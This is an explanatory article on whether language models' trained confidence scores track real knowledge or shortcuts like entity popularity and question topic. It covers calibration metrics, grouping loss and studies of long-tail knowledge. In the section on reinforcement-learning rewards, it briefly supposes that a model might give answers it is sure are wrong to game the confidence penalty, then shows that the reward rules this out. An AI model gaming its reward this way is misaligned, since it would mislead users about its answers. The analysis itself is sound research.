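# Entity Popularity and Surface Cues as Shortcuts for Confidence in Language Models

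## What trained confidence is and what would count as a shortcut

Trained confidence is a learned estimate of the probability that a language model's answer is correct. The estimate comes from the model itself or from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Language models write fluently whether or not they have learned the fact in question, so readers can infer little from an answer's wording about whether to believe it. Models' own confidence estimates are also poor without special training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open models to estimate their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions and found almost no correlation (0.04) between the estimates and actual accuracy.

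Training penalises confidence scores that differ from how often the model is right, but it doesn't specify what the scores should be based on. Models answer more accurately about people, places and works that appear often in their training text (entity popularity), and their accuracy also varies with a question's topic and form. A model could therefore do well in training by estimating how famous the subject is and how often it answers similar questions correctly, without using what it has stored about the fact in question. Researchers disagree about how much of trained confidence works this way.

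### Four reasons for a high number

Suppose somebody asks a model who directed a little-known film. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models almost 11,000 questions about who directed a film. They describe how a model that doesn't know the answer may name a better-known director or the film's producer instead. If the model gives a name with 70% confidence, four different things could have raised that number.

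The question may look easy to any reader because it asks for a single name in a common quiz format. If it offered two directors to choose from, a random guess would be right half the time.

The film or the director may be familiar to this particular model, meaning that its training text mentioned them often and left an internal signal of that frequency. A model can be familiar with an entity without having learned the fact in question. For example, its training text may have included the film's title in fifty festival listings, none of which named the director.

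The model's answers may concentrate on one name, so that if it is asked the question 100 times, with the usual randomness in generation, it gives the same director 95 times. Yax and colleagues call this output consistency. For a question with M options, they divide the entropy of the model's probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) by log M and subtract the result from 1. The score is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. It does not depend on correctness, so a model that puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others scores about 0.88 whether its favoured option is right or wrong. Yax and colleagues measure accuracy as the probability on the correct option, which in this example is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

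Or the model may have retrieved the right fact, which is presumably what most users take a confidence score to reflect.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, divide such information into question-side and model-side. Question-side information is available to every model that reads the question, such as its subject area or whether it is multiple-choice or open-ended. Model-side information depends on the state of one model, such as whether it has the knowledge needed to answer. They criticise the SelfAware benchmark for claiming to test self-knowledge while testing only the question side. It checks whether models can recognise unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", which takes only reading comprehension, and the expected response is the same for a tiny model, a huge model or a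 human being. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, make nearly the same distinction between public and private information.

Popularity is partly question-side and partly model-side. An outsider can estimate it from the question. Ni and colleagues, who have no access to the models' training data, count an entity's sitelinks, roughly the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. But each model also retains a trace of its own exposure to the entity, which can differ from the public count. A film with two sitelinks might be discussed at length on a fan forum that one developer's web crawl collected and another's missed. Neither a high sitelink count nor a strong trace guarantees that the model knows the director's name.

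A shortcut here is a cue that predicts correctness in the training data but does not depend on whether the model holds the fact. Shortcuts cannot always be identified by whether a cue belongs to the question or to the model, because familiarity belongs to the model and is still a shortcut.

| What raises the confidence | Can another reader get it from the question? | Does it depend on holding the fact? |
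|---|---|---|
| The question looks easy | Yes | No |
| The entity is familiar to the model | Partly, by estimating its fame | No |
| The answers concentrate on one name | No | Partly; a firm false belief has the same effect |
| The model retrieved the right fact | No | Yes |

Output consistency is a hard case because a model that has firmly stored the wrong director's name will repeat it as steadily as it would the right one. Yax and colleagues argue that such errors may be undetectable from the inside, since a model has access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth. They therefore treat consistency as a first-person form of self-monitoring. In the third-person form, the model has learned from its record which topics it tends to get right, much as an outside observer might. On their view, a model has no better general evidence about itself than consistency. That seems right for a model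 working from memory alone, and it means that saying a model consulted its own state is a weaker claim than saying it detected whether it had the fact.

### Where the number comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation is token probability. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Ni and colleagues average these probabilities over the answer. This average can overstate the model's confidence in a name. If the director's first name had probability 0.5 and the surname, given the first name, had probability 1, the average would be 0.75, although the model had an even chance of starting on somebody else. Preference training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, also distorts token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found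 that these probabilities were poorly calibrated in such assistants, though a single rescaling largely corrected them.

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced two scores that much later work has taken over. P(True) is the probability a model gives to the proposition that a particular answer is correct. The model sees the question and a proposed director, together with the options "True" and "False", and the score is its probability for "True". P(IK), for "I know", comes before any answer exists and predicts whether the model will get the question right. Kadavath and colleagues regard P(True) as a judgement about the world and P(IK) as a judgement about the model. One of their examples for P(IK) is a question about which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. A model with 52 billion parameters gave 18%, and 78% once the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall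 of Fame. (Any other reader of the prompt would have raised its estimate too, so the example does not by itself separate the two sides.)

Seo and colleagues prefer to study self-knowledge using scores taken before the model answers. They argue that when a judge can see the proposed answer, its task becomes more like reading comprehension of the question and answer, which makes the contribution of the model's own state harder to isolate.

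Verbal confidence is a number the model writes out, such as "70%". It is the only kind of confidence an ordinary chatbot user can ask for. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking instruction-tuned models directly for their confidence worked better than using their token probabilities.

A correctness probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes while processing text, to predict whether the model's answer is right. Ashuach and colleagues use logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the question. P(IK) resembles a correctness probe because Kadavath and colleagues read it from a small added output, but they trained the whole model along with that output, so the activations could change to suit the task.

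### Three measures

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model gives a right answer with confidence 0.9, a wrong one with 0.7, a right one with 0.6 and a wrong one with 0.2, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04. The Brier score is their mean, 0.175. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

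Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration, meaning whether answers given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Researchers usually group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 30 answers at 90% and gets 21 right, the gap is 0.2. If it gives another 10 at 40% and gets 4 right, the gap is zero. The ECE is then 30/40 × 0.2, or 0.15. The grouping affects the result and papers handle it differently, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, use a smoothed version that needs no groups.

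AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The four answers above form four pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in three pairs, and in the fourth it has 0.6 against the wrong answer's 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores.

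Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, or separate them well while being poorly calibrated, so readers need measures of both calibration and separation. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Halving all of a calibrated model's confidence scores makes it underconfident but leaves its AUROC unchanged. Real scores show milder versions of this mismatch. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores for the same model's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Token probability had a better AUROC than a linear probe (0.72 against 0.55) but a much worse ECE (0.36 against 0.10).

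### How the training works

One way to train confidence is to measure how often a model answers correctly and train it to predict that rate. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of a set of trivia questions and graded them. If 20 of the 30 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data, which moves the model's prediction towards two thirds. Yax and colleagues did not need to sample, because they used multiple-choice questions and could read the probability of the correct option directly from the model. They trained a probe and a set of small added weights to bring the predicted accuracy close to that probability.

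The choice of target affects what a model is rewarded for learning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an early study in which Lin and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to state a probability after each answer. The target was the model's accuracy over a group of similar questions. Because every question in the group had the same target, a model could match it exactly by recognising the group, and the target did not reward it for distinguishing the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Targets for single questions, like those of Kadavath and colleagues, can reward that distinction.

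Even a confidence target for a single question measures how often the model succeeds, not what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with an example in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers from that range at random succeeds about 75% of the time, so its correct confidence is about 75%, although it uses no knowledge of composite numbers.

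The other route is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that receive a high reward. Damani and colleagues have the model reason, answer and then state a confidence q. The reward is a correctness score (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the squared difference between q and that score. A right answer at 90% confidence receives 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% receives −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% receives −0.01.

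It is not obvious that this is safe, since a model might give answers it is sure are wrong in order to state 0% and avoid any penalty. Some algebra removes the worry. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

and the expected reward is p minus that, which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². For any given answer the best policy is to state q = p. With q = p the reward is p², so the most probable answer is also the most profitable one. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

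A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, as is the case here. The Brier score is the usual choice in this line of work. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts it to supervised training on the tokens a model uses to state its confidence, and *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward that Damani and colleagues use.

The "true" probability p in that definition depends on the information used to predict it. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that once the model has committed to an answer, the objective probability of its being right is 0 or 1. Anything in between reflects the predictor's limited information. A predictor that uses only the topic and the fame of the film therefore has its own best p, with which it can be perfectly calibrated. The scoring rule favours better information when the model can find and use it, but the score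 doesn't show how the model arrived at a given number.

### Difficulty or knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a model trained on P(IK) might only be estimating how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it can answer the question itself. The two usually agree. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) separates one model's confidence from difficulty for a population of models, and notes that a model can be confident on a question that is hard for most others, or unsure on an easy one. These mismatched cases help show which of the two a model is estimating. If one model can name an obscure film's director and another can't, general difficulty predicts the same confidence for both.

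The question-side answer would gain support if a predictor that sees only the question's text could forecast a model's errors about as well as the model's own activations do. Seo and colleagues built a question-only predictor on a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to hold many facts. The question-side answer would also gain support if a predictor trained on other models' records of right and wrong answers matched a model's predictions about itself, as *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports. Seo and colleagues list patterns these predictors can exploit, such as a model being strong in science and weak in history, or a dataset mixing two-choice and open questions. Some patterns are unrelated to difficulty. For example, a dataset that accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field marks other correct answers wrong, and a predictor can learn which kinds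 of question have incomplete answer keys.

These findings would show that question-side information is enough to reach a given score, but not that the trained model relies on it, since the model could reach the same score another way. Ashuach and colleagues add that similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so another model's activations can substitute for the target model's private signals and hide them.

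Evidence for the model-side answer would have to come from cases where the question stays the same and the model's knowledge varies. One test uses a disagreement subset, which contains the questions that one of two models gets right and the other gets wrong. If a model's own activations predict its correctness on these questions better than another model's activations do, this self-prediction advantage is hard to explain by topic or format. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to checkpoints, which are versions of a single model saved at different stages of training. They collect questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another does not. If confidence depended only on the question, it would be the same at both checkpoints and so could match the model's correctness at only one of them.

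A score that tracks only familiarity could pass both of these tests. The film's title may appear more often in one model's training data than in another's, and a later checkpoint has trained on more text about nearly everything, so the score would rise in roughly the right places. To rule that out, a study has to hold familiarity steady while knowledge of the particular fact varies. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) takes a first step by testing whether, among similarly obscure entities, confidence is higher for the facts a model had actually learned. For the film, the decisive comparison would be between two titles that appeared equally often in training, where the model has learned the director of only one.

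## Why a score built on popularity and topic can be well calibrated

Researchers need comparisons like that one because a score computed only from a film's fame and the question's topic and length can be perfectly calibrated, and can also do fairly well on the Brier score and AUROC.

### Why any group average is calibrated

Let Y be 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let Z be the cues available to a predictor: popularity, topic and length. Suppose the predictor's score, S, is the fraction of past questions with the same Z that the model answered correctly. In symbols, S = E[Y | Z], the expected value of Y given Z.

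Now collect all the questions that get a score of 0.7. They may be a mixed lot, for example short questions about well-known footballers and long ones about minor rivers. The model is right on 70% of the footballer questions and 70% of the river questions, since otherwise they would have different scores, so it is right on 70% of the mixture:

E[Y | S = s] = E[ E[Y | Z] | S = s ] = s.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves the general result that every conditional probability is reliable, the forecasting term for calibrated. This holds however little information Z contains. The proof assumes that the predictor has learned the averages accurately and that new questions come from the same mix as the old ones. The same reasoning applies within any group that Z defines, so the score is also calibrated for famous entities alone and for history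 questions alone.

A proper scoring rule rewards such a score too, since, as Bröcker shows, no other forecast based on the same information has a better expected score. The model can improve only with information that separates questions it had been treating alike. If S′ is the calibrated score based on Z plus some further signal, the Brier score falls by

E[(S′ − S)²],

the average squared difference between the new scores and the old, which is never negative. The theorem behind *ConfTuner* states that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value nearest to its true chance of being right, given the whole question. If the model has extracted only fame from the question, the loss is lowest at the value nearest to the average for that level of fame.

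### What the Brier score adds up

The Brier score mixes calibration with how much the scores distinguish. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy (1973) with separating them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty
= E[(S − E[Y | S])²] − Var(E[Y | S]) + Var(Y).

Let a be the model's accuracy on questions with score s. By the same algebra as for the training reward, the average squared error on these questions is (s − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaged over all scores, (s − a)² gives the reliability term, and a(1 − a) gives the variation in outcomes that remains among questions with the same score. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) finishes the derivation with the law of total variance, which implies that this remaining variation equals the total variance of the outcomes minus the variance of accuracy across scores.

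The reliability term has a confusing name, since it measures miscalibration and zero is the best value. Resolution is large when accuracy differs a lot between high and low scores. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time. A score beats the constant forecast of overall accuracy if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. (Other authors prefer other names. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) has miscalibration and discrimination, and notes that researchers still argue over the exact form of the terms after half a century.)

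Resolution can easily outweigh a calibration error. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ten confidence methods on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity. On ordinary instruction-tuned models, Hidden Score had an ECE of 0.05 but an AUROC of only 0.57. SAPLMA, a correctness probe, had a worse ECE (0.13) but a better AUROC (0.88) and a better Brier score (0.15 against 0.21).

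### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half about famous entities and half about obscure ones. It gets 80% of the questions about famous entities right and 20% of the others. The fame score is 0.8 for every famous entity and 0.2 for every obscure one.

The score has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 in both the famous and obscure groups. The AUROC compares each of the 500 right answers with each of the 500 wrong ones, counting ties as half. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of these pairs, the right answer is about a famous entity and the wrong one is about an obscure entity, so the right answer scores higher. The two scores tie in another 32%, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Within either group, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

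Suppose instead that a detector reads whether the model holds the fact. It is wrong on 10% of questions, and this error rate is the same for right and wrong answers and in both groups. The detector score is 0.9 when it detects the fact and 0.1 when it does not.

| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier | AUROC, all questions | AUROC within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every question | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
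| Fame only | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Detector only | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fame and detector | 0 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The detector does better here only because it is accurate. A detector that is wrong 20% of the time would give scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model would be right on 400 of the 500 questions scored 0.8, exactly as with the fame score. The two would have the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC, and would tie on any other measure computed from scores and outcomes alone, even though only the detector's scores are based on the model's knowledge. Good aggregate results therefore don't show what a confidence score is based on.

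Good calibration scores don't guarantee a useful model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes a run trained with a logarithmic reward that ended with an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001 and ECE of 0.005. The model's accuracy had fallen from 11% to 0.01%, but it scored well on calibration because it gave almost no confidence to its answers, nearly all of which were wrong.

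Popularity is nevertheless legitimate evidence. In the last row of the table, adding fame to the 10% detector lowers the Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.075. The detector gives a positive verdict on 90 of the 100 obscure questions the model gets right and on 40 of the 400 it gets wrong. The model is right on 90 of these 130 questions, so the best score for them is 0.69, not 0.9. For a famous entity, the best score after the same verdict is 0.97. Doctors reason the same way when they discount a positive test for a rare disease.

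Fame is a shortcut, but an ideal forecaster with an imperfect detector would still use it, so a correlation between confidence and popularity doesn't prove that a model has gone wrong. How much fame should count depends on the detector. If the detector were wrong only 1% of the time, adding fame would improve the Brier score by about 0.0002. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in image and toy classifiers by calculating how much the best possible classifier would rely on the shortcut and counting only the excess as bias. Doing that calculation for a language model would require knowing how good its internal detector could be.

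### Grouping loss

Within each of its two groups, the fame score assigns one value to cases whose true probabilities differ. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the resulting error "grouping loss". It gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of people. Sixty per cent of them have cancer, but the set could consist of one half in which everyone has it and another half in which 20% do.

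For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score. The Brier score then splits into calibration loss (the reliability term), grouping loss and an irreducible remainder. In the worked example, if no score could beat the combination of fame and detector, then 0.085 of the fame score's 0.16 is grouping loss and 0.075 is irreducible. If it were possible to tell exactly which answers were right, all 0.16 would be grouping loss.

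Recalibration can make confidence match accuracy on average without making it any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 but is right only 80% of the time. The wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 and the ECE to zero, but anyone who noticed the unit conversions could still predict every error.

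Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration because nobody observes the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues get a lower bound by splitting the cases that share a score into regions and comparing accuracy between them. If cases scored 0.7 divide into two regions of equal size with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01. They use half the data to choose the regions with a decision tree, measure accuracy on the other half, and correct for differences expected by chance. The bound misses any variation in the true probabilities within a region. Dey and colleagues propose an audit that tests whether the remaining errors are related to chosen features of the question or answer, and it likewise misses patterns that those features don't capture.

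Testing a score within popularity groups can therefore mean checking its calibration or computing its AUROC in each group, and in the worked example the two tests favor different scores. The fame score passes the calibration check because it exactly matches average accuracy for both famous and obscure entities. The detector score fails because answers it scores at 0.9 are right 97% of the time for famous entities and 69% for obscure ones. But within each group, the fame score has an AUROC of 0.5 and the detector score has 0.90. The AUROC test is the one that shows whether a score contains information beyond popularity.

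In the main study of grouping loss in language models, *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) took about 10,000 facts for each of three relations (birth dates, founders of businesses and composers of songs) from a knowledge base and recorded how many Wikipedia pages link to each entity. They got confidence scores from LLaMA and Mistral models by asking for a number and by sampling several answers and checking whether they contradict one another. For birth dates, Mistral-7B's agreement-based scores looked well calibrated across 5,000 people. When the people were split by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and the French but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

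Chen and colleagues found that, at the same confidence, the models were right more often about well-known entities than about obscure ones. A score that took full account of popularity would leave no such difference, so the finding means that these scores, which came from methods without confidence training, gave popularity too little weight.

Ordinary recalibration didn't help with the differences between groups. For LLaMA-7B's agreement scores on composers, it cut calibration loss by more than 99%, but the estimated grouping loss nearly doubled. The remedy was to use a decision tree to sort questions into eight groups by the model's internal representation of the question, then recalibrate each group separately. Compared with ordinary recalibration, this cut grouping loss by about nine tenths and the Brier score by a fifth. The gain came from information about the kind of question, although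 the representation may also contain some information about whether the model can answer correctly.

Other work requires confidence scores to be calibrated within groups of questions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a model can be calibrated on average while being underconfident on questions about state capitals and overconfident on requests for academic citations. Multicalibration requires calibration in many groups at once, and the groups may overlap, as *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) explains. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) requires it within sets of similar question-answer pairs, and acknowledges that what the guarantee means to a user depends on how finely the sets are drawn. These requirements are sensible, but if the groups are topics and popularity bands, a score based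 only on topic and popularity can meet them all. Meeting them therefore shows that a model uses information about the question, but not that it uses anything else.

### When training would favour the cheap cue

A proper scoring rule rewards a finer signal in proportion to what it adds to the cues a model already uses. Suppose the best detector a model can learn from its internal state is wrong 30% of the time. The detector alone would lower the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, while popularity alone lowers it to 0.16. Adding the detector to popularity lowers the score only to about 0.143. This further improvement of about 0.017 is less than a fifth of the 0.09 the model gained by learning popularity.

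Increments of that size occur in practice. Dey and colleagues added a model's internal activations to a predictor that already used the model's probabilities for each answer option. The activations clearly improved the Brier score in two of eight comparisons, by 0.008 and 0.011, and the other six were inconclusive. The answer probabilities already contain information from the model, so the result isn't about popularity, but it shows how little a later signal can add.

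A network's reliance on a cue also depends on how easily it can extract that cue. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial datasets in which a core cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. A second cue, the shortcut, agreed less often, but they scaled it up so that it had a larger effect on the input. With the shortcut at 85% agreement and 64 times the scale, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models. In a version with images, a standard vision network favoured the colour of the larger of two shapes even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better.

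*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) offers the related explanation that far more settings of a network's weights implement simple cues than complicated ones, so training is more likely to land on a simple one. Researchers disagree about whether this bias is unavoidable. Hermann and colleagues describe it as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) replaced the usual activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, with learned ones and could steer networks towards either of two cues in an image, though it didn't eliminate shortcut learning.

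All of these experiments used classifiers much smaller than a language model, and none trained confidence. Applying their results to confidence in language models assumes that a model can detect fame and topic in its own activations more easily than it can detect whether a particular fact is present. This seems likely for topic, which a model needs in order to answer at all, but it would have to be tested for fame.

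Confidence training can produce coarse scores. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state a confidence before reasoning and another one afterwards. When training rewarded the early estimate together with everything else from the start, the estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered, so the authors trained the early estimate first. A score based on a few broad groups would also take only a handful of values, but estimates can collapse this way without following any cue.

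The choice of training data and target can change what training rewards. If every training question concerned an equally obscure entity, fame would not help predict correctness, and training would reward the detector in full. Targets for individual responses help for a similar reason. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a target that mixes the model's success rate on a question with the correctness of the particular response, and proves that the best single confidence for the question is still the true success rate. The correctness part of the target also rewards distinguishing good responses from bad ones to the same question. Fame and topic can't help with this because they are the same for every response.

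### Whether the source matters if the numbers are accurate

One view is that users need accurate confidence scores, and it doesn't matter whether the scores come from introspection or from an entity's fame. Similarly, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is useful if it rains on 70% of such days, however the forecaster arrived at it. Decision theory supports part of this view. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that if someone must decide using the score alone, calibrating it and applying the threshold that fits the costs gives the best possible decisions.

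Suppose accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and checking an answer as a loss of 0.25. The user then does best to accept answers with a confidence of at least 0.75 and check the rest. Without any confidence scores, the user would do best to check all 1,000 answers, for a total loss of 250. With the fame score, the user accepts the 500 answers about famous entities, 100 of which are wrong, and checks the other 500, for a total loss of 225. The score reduces the loss by 10% even though it has no access to the model's knowledge.

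But the theorem covers only decisions based on that score. The same paper calls the rest of the shortfall grouping regret, the loss from lacking a score that separates cases within a group. In the example, the 10% detector would reduce the cost to 175. A coarse score also means that a user must accept or reject all the answers in a group together. A user who accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence would accept none based on the fame score. Dey and colleagues saw an extreme case with mathematics problems, where adjusting the scores lowered the highest from 0.900015 to 0.899516. That put it below the threshold of 0.9, and the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero.

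The case for caring about the source of a score is stronger when the user wants to know about one fact. A user who asks for the director of an obscure film learns from a score of 0.2 that the model is usually wrong about obscure things. The model gives that same score to its 100 right answers and its 400 wrong answers about obscure entities, and it gives 0.8 to all 100 of its wrong answers about famous ones.

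Changes in the question mix are the other main worry, and their effect depends on what changes. If the proportion of obscure entities rises but accuracy within each group stays the same, the fame score remains perfectly calibrated. On obscure entities alone, its ECE is still zero, though its AUROC falls to 0.5. The detector score keeps its AUROC of 0.90 and its Brier score of 0.09 there but becomes overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.11. Good calibration on a new mix therefore doesn't show that a score reflects what the model knows.

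The fame score becomes miscalibrated if the link between fame and accuracy changes after training. Suppose users start asking for minor details about famous people, and accuracy on famous entities drops from 80% to 30%. The fame score is still 0.8, so its ECE on those questions is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.46, worse than saying 0.5 every time. The detector's Brier score stays at 0.09 as long as its own error rate holds. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found the reverse of the usual link between fame and accuracy, so a predictor that had learned to trust famous names would have given its highest scores to answers that were almost always wrong. On the paper's multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 45% when models chose an obscure option and 3% when they chose a highly popular one, while average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59.

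## How accuracy varies with entity frequency and question form

The worked example assumed that a model correctly answers 80% of questions about famous entities and 20% of questions about obscure ones. Real models are also more accurate on famous entities, but fame usually predicts their errors less well than in the example. Two studies from 2022 established this pattern in models that are now several generations old, and most measurements from 2026 still show it.

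### Counting the documents behind a fact

A direct test requires estimating how often each fact appeared in a model's training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an entity linker, which matches names in text to entries in a knowledge base, over 2.1 terabytes of text. For a question such as which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Such documents don't always state how the two are connected. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

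Accuracy rose steeply with the number of documents that supported the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) got 25% right when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents, and so did GPT-Neo models once the prompt included the right paragraph. The models therefore do worse on rare questions because they have trouble recalling the facts, not because the questions are harder to understand.

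To test whether supporting documents cause higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the C4 web corpus. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each band of supporting-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document that supported any of these questions, and trained a second model on the rest of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many supporting documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, so the deletion could not lower accuracy much.

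This is good evidence that exposure causes accuracy, although the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model therefore trained for fewer steps and was slightly weaker in general, which may explain a little of the drop. A bigger limitation for studying shortcuts is that deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence also reduces how often Dante appears in the training data. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of losing the fact from the effect of losing familiarity with the entity.

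### PopQA and the effect of model size

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, and counting the documents that mention an entity takes a lot of computation. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead measured the popularity of the entity in a question by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by sampling facts of 16 types, such as directors, authors and countries, from the Wikidata knowledge base and putting them into fixed templates. They included many obscure entities because common question sets mostly concern well-known ones.

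For almost every type of fact, accuracy rose with the logarithm of page views. The correlation was about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3. If, as before, half the questions concern famous entities and the model is right half the time overall, a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 70% accuracy on famous entities and 30% on obscure ones. A fame score would then have a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.16 and 0.80 in the worked example. It would predict correctness well above chance but leave most of the variation unexplained.

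The correlation was stronger in larger models because size mostly helped with popular entities. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and GPT-3 got only 19%. Mallen and colleagues also built a system that retrieved text from Wikipedia only when the entity's popularity fell below a threshold and otherwise relied on the model's memory. It raised accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. The system chose between the two before the model answered, using only information about the question.

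The two studies disagree about how much larger models help with rare questions. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents rose steadily with the logarithm of its parameter count. They extrapolated that matching human accuracy would take about 10^18 parameters, though their introduction gives 10^15. Mallen and colleagues saw almost no improvement on questions about the least popular entities and suggested that earlier studies had tested mainly popular ones. Neither group expected ordinary growth in model size to solve the problem.

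### Measurements on current models

Larger models have since learned many more obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among models with published sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. The gain was largest in the fourth tier, at about 30 points, and was about 2 points in the seventh and most obscure tier. In the sixth tier, GPT-5.5 got 67% right, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models, got 16.5% without extended reasoning. The best models scored 22% to 28% in the seventh tier, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses.

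These tiers can't measure the effect of popularity precisely. Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models answered them, so part of any decline from tier to tier comes from the assignment itself. The method also scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%, a gap Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals, not lost knowledge.

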